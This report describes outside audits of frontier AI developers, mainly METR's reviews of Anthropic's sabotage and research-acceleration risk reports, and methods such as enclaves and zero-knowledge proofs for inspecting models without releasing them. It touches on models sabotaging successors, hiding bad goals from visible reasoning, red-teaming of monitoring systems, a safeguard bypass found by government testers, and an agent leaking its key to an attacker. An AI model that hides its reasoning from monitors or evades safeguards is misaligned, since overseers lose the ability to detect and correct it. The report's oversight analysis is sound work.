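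In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The argument covered nine ways a model could set up a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or planting hidden weaknesses in code.

Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft of its internal team's criticism, sample data from earlier tests and the internal evidence behind a decision about how capable Opus 4 was. METR also asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument depended on. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. Testing the model could not have answered some of them, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the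 evidence behind it.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without mentioning it in its visible reasoning, so a clean reasoning record was weaker evidence than Anthropic had assumed.

Anthropic changed its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Readers therefore got a better argument than they would have without METR, though they couldn't see most of the problems Anthropic had fixed.

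Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed from the report. METR compared the full and public versions to assess how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons applied, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains its models. METR judged them reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, because the missing details mattered to the conclusion.

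This check is useful because readers can't see what was redacted. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and it acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic had supplied nearly all of the evidence specific to the review, and METR had few ways to find out whether anything was missing.

METR's next reviews were more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release,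 including the results of METR's own tests.

METR published two reviews of the report, one of the version it first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the first. It had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the later versions, Anthropic's original mistakes would have been much harder to notice.

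The February report also exposed a gap in METR's check on redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic had summarised or omitted this evidence instead of blacking out passages, and it didn't ask METR to comment on any particular redaction. METR therefore didn't assess whether the omissions were appropriate. A developer can keep as much secret by writing a vague report as by redacting a detailed one, and a reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss this.

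### The four-company pilot

Reviewing one company's report can't show whether its rivals are more careful. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a single public report.

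The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement, but also describes several concessions METR made to get the companies to take part.

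A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Nothing suggests that any company left this way, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. The companies that stayed also knew throughout that they could leave if the review went badly.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't flag those cuts individually.

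METR also admitted that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the pilot's design and the decisions METR made during it. It objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Some of these choices would be reasonable anywhere, since a careful auditor leaves out claims it can't defend. But METR had two reasons to leave them out, and an outsider can't know how much each one influenced the decision. Avoiding comparisons also removes the pressure that companies feel when a ranking, such as the transparency index, might embarrass them.

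METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for describing the concessions, because few auditors in any industry tell readers how a client relationship affected their judgement. But its admission also shows that the need for another invitation can influence even a reviewer who refuses payment.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its most detailed review so far, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. At 40 hours a week each, that is roughly 1,100 hours of work, compared with 240 for the British team in the sandbagging game.

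METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on staff and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It also held about 15 interviews. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside review of a frontier developer that had included more than one staff interview. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and conversations and didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

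Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In its main benchmark analysis, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

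This result depended partly on the confidential data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of newer internal models made that explanation much harder to defend. METR could also place the models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline, because it knew when most employees started using each one.

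The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains in its first paragraph that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

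METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The result is similar to a financial auditor's qualified opinion, except that METR had seen the evidence but couldn't show it to anybody else.

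A dispute about the cause of the speed-up shows the effect most clearly. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The rate of progress doubles only if computing power for experiments doubles too, and the extra computing power then accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

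METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas. Anthropic's records could presumably help settle the question. Outsiders have to reason from what a company in Anthropic's position would have wanted to do, and can't tell whether METR had already considered the objection and had good evidence against it. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

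### Two versions of one risk report

During the same visit, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

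A factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below that rate, while readers of the private report would have learned that the company wasn't sure.

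METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording accurately described the central estimate but was far too definite. An estimate of 1.97 isn't meaningfully different from 2 when reasonable methods give answers that differ by much more than 0.03.

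METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before this, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

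This is probably the best example of what a confidential review can do for the public. No outsider could have discovered the difference by testing Claude, and Anthropic's employees had no obvious reason to publicise it. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the private version and not stopping METR from describing the difference. But the public learned about it around three months late, during a period when people were arguing about the pace of AI research.

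### What developers could remove or block

The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal, even within a few weeks. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under older, stricter terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusion at its request. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed and explained that the removals hadn't affected the conclusions.

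| Review | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What readers didn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Withhold approval for publication | Details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The full report, internal material and interviews | Keep non-public material confidential | The checklist answers and some technical details |
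| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Leave silently, or remove non-public facts about itself | Some details that supported the main claims |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or cut any part of it | No redactions |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data on models, training and staff, and about 15 interviews | Remove any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

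Anthropic cut nothing from the review over which it had the most formal power, and it cut the most from the review that gave METR the most access. This makes sense because a reviewer who sees training data and forecasts could reveal many more secrets than one who sees only a finished report. To judge a review, readers therefore need to know both how much access the reviewer had and how much of the evidence the company cut.

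A company's veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers who know about it may soften their report in advance. Using a veto may leave no trace, so nobody can tell from the published reviews how often companies do it.

### Embedded evaluators and Accenture

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Early versions were brief. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

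In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September, when it also signed a White House accord on the subject. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into in July.

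Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR clearly meets the financial condition. The operational condition is harder to meet for any organisation whose main work is to study frontier developers from the inside. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR would keep its donations but lose some of its most valuable material.

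Accenture raises a different problem because its partnership with Anthropic includes commitments of $1 billion, and its main business is helping other companies adopt technology such as Anthropic's. A critical evaluation could therefore hurt a much larger commercial relationship. Arthur Andersen had the same conflict at Enron, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted such conflicts.

Accenture has many more staff than METR and long experience of checking how large organisations follow their own procedures. It may therefore be better suited than a small team of AI researchers to tasks such as confirming that hundreds of Anthropic employees completed a required safety review. Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by giving Accenture narrow questions like this and leaving judgements about catastrophic risk to evaluators with no commercial interest.

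### Tests by rivals and governments

A competitor already has the expertise and staff to test a frontier model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings that August. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual external filters so that the tests would reveal more about the models themselves.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70% of cases on one test. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made more mistakes. Each company learned from tests its own staff hadn't designed, which addresses the problem of shared blind spots.

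But the companies tested models that were already on sale, through an interface and without access to the weights or training data, which neither would readily show a rival. Rivals have a commercial reason to find faults, but a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return, so the arrangement could also encourage them to soften their criticism. Two reports are too few to tell which effect is stronger.

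Governments don't compete with developers and can keep secrets of their own. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute had similar access, and the two institutes published joint tests of a Claude model and an OpenAI model later that year. Although taxpayers fund this work, it is second-party auditing by this report's definitions because the agreements were voluntary and the institutes had no legal power to demand access to a model.

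These tests have led to some repairs. OpenAI says that in 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Government testers also found a general method for getting past Anthropic's safeguards, which led the company to redesign part of them. In both cases the testers reported to people who could fix the problem immediately. Secrecy protected users in the meantime, and the companies told the public about the flaws after fixing them.

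### The arguments over secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping evidence from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The first reason is easy to accept for an unfixed flaw, because no audit report should include a working method for getting a model to help with a bioweapon.

The second reason came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's November report harder to check, but argued, as Brinsa relates, that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who worry about the speed of AI development have reason to agree, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up every developer. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the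 public when the report came out. METR recorded the argument without endorsing it. A year earlier, it had examined Anthropic's much smaller redactions one by one and judged them reasonable.

Access also creates some risk of leaks, because the reviewer becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year and believes neither exposed sensitive information.

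Critics think the developers withhold too much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on outsiders who verify safety claims in private. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to depend on judgements whose basis they can't see. The argument carries some weight because Cotra works at METR, though the essay expresses a personal view.

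The secrecy also extended within METR. When Cotra, a METR employee, argued in November that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold, the argument rested on METR's public report. Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but would rather have a redacted report than none. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to readers who could act on it and whom Anthropic hadn't chosen, though it wouldn't inform the public directly.

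The choice also depends on what would happen without the agreement. If Anthropic had refused to admit METR, the public would have had only the August report, with its statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. Under the agreement, people outside the company learned that this statement was doubtful, that internal models supported a faster trend, and that important evidence remained hidden. That gain becomes a loss if people treat the reviewer's conclusion as settled and stop asking for the evidence, or if a developer uses a favorable confidential review as a reason to avoid stronger oversight.

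### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a well-informed review achieves little if the developer ignores it. Stephen Casper, who led the earlier paper on black-box access, and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then selected 211 unfavourable findings that came from tests of identifiable models or developers and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

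For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company explicitly credited the finding and described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such statement for 154 of them, or 86.0%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19.0%, and only one case involved binding action.

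Companies may have fixed some of the problems in the 86.0% figure without announcing it, or announced a fix without naming the people who found the problem. Confidentiality makes this more likely, since describing a fix in detail may reveal the weakness. The study also covers reports by outsiders who had no agreement with the developer, so the figure isn't a failure rate for second-party audits.

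There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers could count only published findings. If a company vetoes a report or quietly leaves a pilot, its response to the reviewer's criticism can't appear in the data, and these may be the cases where companies were least willing to change.

The study is therefore best read as a measure of what the public can verify, and the record is poor by that standard. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs. A developer could adopt part of this without revealing any more of its secrets by publishing a list of the findings it has received, the date by which it will respond to each, and the name of the outsider who will test the repair.

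## Ways to inspect training data and weights without releasing them

Much of the argument about access is about copying, because a developer that hands over its weights can never be sure of getting every copy back. Publishing a list of audit findings gives away very little by comparison. Courts, statistical agencies and cryptographers have found ways for an outsider to learn something about an asset without taking a copy, though each also stops the outsider from doing something useful.

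### What a developer risks by opening each asset

A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, so a developer can do a lot to keep the weights in the building by banning storage drives and blocking network connections. These measures don't stop a visitor from memorizing a trick that makes training cheaper, which may fit into one sentence.

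Training data can contain copyrighted books and articles, as well as personal details that people posted years ago and forgot. Competitors could also learn from its composition what data to collect. Privacy deserves more weight than a developer's concern about exposing unlawful copying, because people have a claim to privacy whoever inspects the data, while the developer mainly wants to avoid being caught.

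Even a narrow audit can raise privacy problems. Testing a lending system for discrimination, for example, might require personal data about loan applicants, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA concluded that developers need to vet researchers before giving them access to some parts of a system, and to monitor and limit what they do there.

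| Asset | What the developer risks | What can limit the risk | What the auditor then loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft of the whole model, perhaps by people who would remove its safeguards | A secure enclave or a cryptographic proof | Freedom to explore the model's internals and retrain it at will |
| Training data | Exposure of personal data, copyright claims, and help to competitors | A reading room, or queries that the owner approves | Copies of the evidence, and much of the chance to notice something unexpected |
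| Training code and methods | Loss of ideas that a visitor can remember and a rival can use | A small team with a duty of confidentiality | Freedom to publish its reasons or ask colleagues for help |
| Users' conversations | Exposure of customers' private lives | Removing names, or releasing only totals | Context that might explain why a conversation went wrong |

### Reading rooms and OpenAI's training data

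The simplest way to protect the data is to have auditors work where it is kept. The US government does this at its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers with a special sworn status leave their electronics outside, work at a secure computer, submit their code for review and go home without any results. If the project passes, an employee runs the code and sends them the output, according to OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a tutorial from a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data.

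Lawyers have used similar rules to inspect the training data of a frontier developer. A group of authors, including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, sued OpenAI in California for training on their books without permission. In September 2024, the two sides filed an inspection protocol with the court:

- OpenAI would provide the data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet access.
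- The authors' lawyers and experts had to show identification, sign a visitor log and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
- They couldn't bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room.
- They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI supplied, but couldn't copy any of the training data into them.

These rules work well for a question that the inspector can state in advance, such as whether a particular novel is in the data, but much less well for open-ended research. A lawyer who found a client's chapter could note that it was there but couldn't copy the passage into the notes. An AI researcher would face a further problem, because finding out how a group of documents affected a model usually means running software on both the documents and the model, probably many times.

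The New York Times and the Daily News, which sued OpenAI in New York, searched the company's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the search results and programs stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and original file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to determine where their articles had been used to build OpenAI's models. The lawyers said that a week of work had to be redone, though they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.

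OpenAI disputed this account. Its lawyers said that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. They said there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

Whoever was right, the newspapers' work was on a computer that their opponent controlled. An auditor's work in a developer's reading room is vulnerable in the same way, and an accident there can look like sabotage. The developer could reduce this risk by letting a neutral company host the machine, or by making encrypted backups of the auditor's work that only the auditor can open.

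Inspectors in a reading room also can't see data the developer has already deleted. In a separate case brought by the Authors Guild, court papers unsealed in May 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two datasets, "books1" and "books2", which it had used to train GPT-3. The Guild's lawyers believed the datasets contained more than 100,000 published books. OpenAI said it had deleted them in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. The employees who had compiled them had left the company. An inspector who saw only the surviving data would have missed what may have been the most important evidence, so auditors of training data also need records of what the developer collected and deleted.

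### The auditor as a leak

METR often works with unreleased models from its own offices, so it has had to write its own rules. It uses codenames, lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model generate or read that model's outputs, and makes a separate, restricted copy of its software for each evaluation.

Many of the rules concern conversation. METR tells its staff not to put sensitive names in calendar entries, because screens outside meeting rooms display them. Staff also shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone who heard enough denials could work out which models it can access. METR also lists betting on public prediction markets as a risk when staff may have inside knowledge of the subject. New employees practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

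Under these precautions, METR's staff can make specific points about a developer in public, but any comment must be based on public information, and they should avoid sweeping judgements except in official communications. A researcher who has seen several companies' unreleased models may therefore be less free to compare them publicly than an outside commentator without that access.

In August 2026, METR described that year's two security incidents. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written software disabled the login check without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access. METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had provided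 the access for free, so there was no bill and no spending limit.

METR's practice of separating people by what they need to know limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. The May incident was more worrying because that separation failed. METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website, and the database, which should have held results only from non-sensitive models, also held some from sensitive ones. At about the same time, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models were using AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's systems, and they tried the exposed page in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any non-public data. An independent security researcher reported the flaw to METR, which paid a reward.

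METR had only a Type 1 SOC 2 certification, which doesn't show whether controls keep working. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems. Neither incident exposed a developer's weights or training data, so they aren't evidence that auditors would lose these if they had them. But they do show that attackers already treat an evaluator as a possible route to frontier models, which gives developers some reason to prefer methods that don't leave valuable material with the auditor.

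### Questions that the owner approves

OpenMined's software lets an auditor ask questions about data without receiving the data:

1. The developer sets up a server with the real data or model, along with a fake version.
2. The auditor downloads the fake version and uses it to write and debug the code for the audit.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer decides whether to allow it.
4. If the developer agrees, the server runs the code on the real asset and the auditor downloads the answer.

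Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gave advice about medicine doses to users who said they were children. The fake log might contain a hundred invented conversations in the same format as the real log. The auditor could use it to write a program that counts the relevant conversations. The program would then run on the real log, and the auditor would receive only the count, without reading anybody's messages.

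This is more flexible than an ordinary interface, which supports only the queries its builders anticipated, and the auditor doesn't have to travel. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the nonprofit has developed its software through pilots and partnerships with companies including Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners.

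The biggest drawback is that the developer sees each question before deciding whether to answer it. It can refuse an awkward question, or fix a problem before approving the question that would reveal it. The server's answers are also accurate only for the data somebody loaded onto it. A subtler problem is that fake data shows the auditor which fields exist but not what is strange about the contents of the real ones. An auditor reading real conversations might notice that the chatbot behaves oddly late at night, but one working from fake data would probably never think to write code to look for this.

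Approving each of an auditor's questions separately doesn't guarantee privacy. If the auditor asks how many users discussed bankruptcy and the answer is 1,204, that number identifies nobody. But if the auditor then asks for the same count without one named user and the answer is 1,203, the two answers together reveal that this user discussed bankruptcy. The developer therefore has to keep track of all earlier answers, or make each answer less precise by adding a small random error.

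In the New York copyright litigation, the parties disagreed about who should search ChatGPT's conversation logs. The news organisations wanted a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer private conversations, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust the defendant's searches. A developer that volunteers for an audit can insist on running the queries itself, but a court can order it to hand over the data.

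### Secure enclaves

Requiring the developer to approve each query protects its training data and weights, but it also shows the developer the auditor's questions. Many safety tests need those questions kept secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them. A secure enclave can hide the data and weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer.

An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running and signs the hash with the key, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. If the hash matches that of software whose code is public, the developer and the auditor both know, before they send their secrets, what the enclave will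 do with them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) turns this into a protocol for auditing AI models. The developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test questions and scoring code, all encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, along with a signed statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The statement is stored in a public log. If the developer later serves customers from an enclave too, each reply can include evidence that it came from the audited model.

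Releasing only one result protects the weights from a dishonest auditor. Secret audit code could try to copy out the weights, but a 64-bit number can carry only 64 bits of an 800-gigabyte file. The restriction also limits what an honest auditor can learn. In one test, the model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, and an auditor who receives only that figure can't tell whether the answers were mildly rude or dangerous. Letting the auditor read those answers would make the audit more useful, but it would weaken the protection of the weights.

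Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their enclave had little memory and couldn't use a graphics processor, so they had to compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the protected test cost almost 50 times as much. They expected this difference to fall to as little as five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

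The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a company audits the compressed model and sells the original, the audit could miss a dangerous ability that compression weakened.

The first trials with real companies avoided any serious risk. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues) describes a small test that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The test used GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset, so a leak would have harmed nobody.

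A pilot announced in August 2026 used assets that their owners actually wanted to keep secret. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the responses. This was clear progress since January, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that such tools had handled only small systems outside commercial use.

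Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had previously relied on contracts and a promise not to log the questions. An evaluator cannot easily check such a promise. Under the new arrangement, Google could not have tracked the questions the way Meta reportedly tracked the Japanese regulators' searches.

The pilot was still limited. Flash-Lite was far from Google's strongest model, and the evaluators ran benchmarks, which showed how the model answered but not how it worked internally. In principle, evaluators could also use an enclave to run white-box tests or fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities, but both sides would have to agree in advance on what information could leave the enclave. The tests also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on the company they were examining to provide a secure system.

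Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that all parties must trust the hardware maker, and they cite several known attacks on enclaves. Running the same test on different makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce. But each additional enclave would hold another copy of the weights, and an attacker could steal the model by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

Developers have their own reasons to improve enclave-like servers. Anthropic sees them as one way to protect Claude's weights from theft, and work on them for that purpose should also make protected audits cheaper.

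### Proving a reply without revealing the model

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that reveals nothing useful about them and that it can't later match to different weights. When the model answers a prompt, the developer also produces a proof of the following statement: there are weights W that match the published commitment C, and running the model F with these weights on prompt x gives reply y, or

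Commit(W) = C and F(W, x) = y.

Anyone with C, x, y and the proof can check this without seeing W. If the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

An auditor can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple version of the method works for multiplying matrices, which is most of what a language model does. Suppose someone says that the matrices A and B multiply to give D. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Dr. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes about 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for multiplying A and B directly. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 2 billion, the chance of missing an error in D is at most about one in 2 billion. Proof systems rely on random checks of this general kind, with extra steps to keep the matrices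 secret and to stop the prover from predicting the random numbers.

In 2024, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to a whole audit with a protocol called ZKAudit. The developer commits to both its training data and its weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. The developer can then answer questions about either, such as whether the data contains a particular copyrighted image, and prove that each answer is correct. The protocol worked for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which were far smaller than large language models.

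Proofs about language models cover only the replies and not the training, so they take far less computation. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a reply from a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip.

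*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced a rival system the same month, designed for models whose weights are already public. The table combines Solberg's figures for both systems with the FlashProve figures from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
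| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 a second |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
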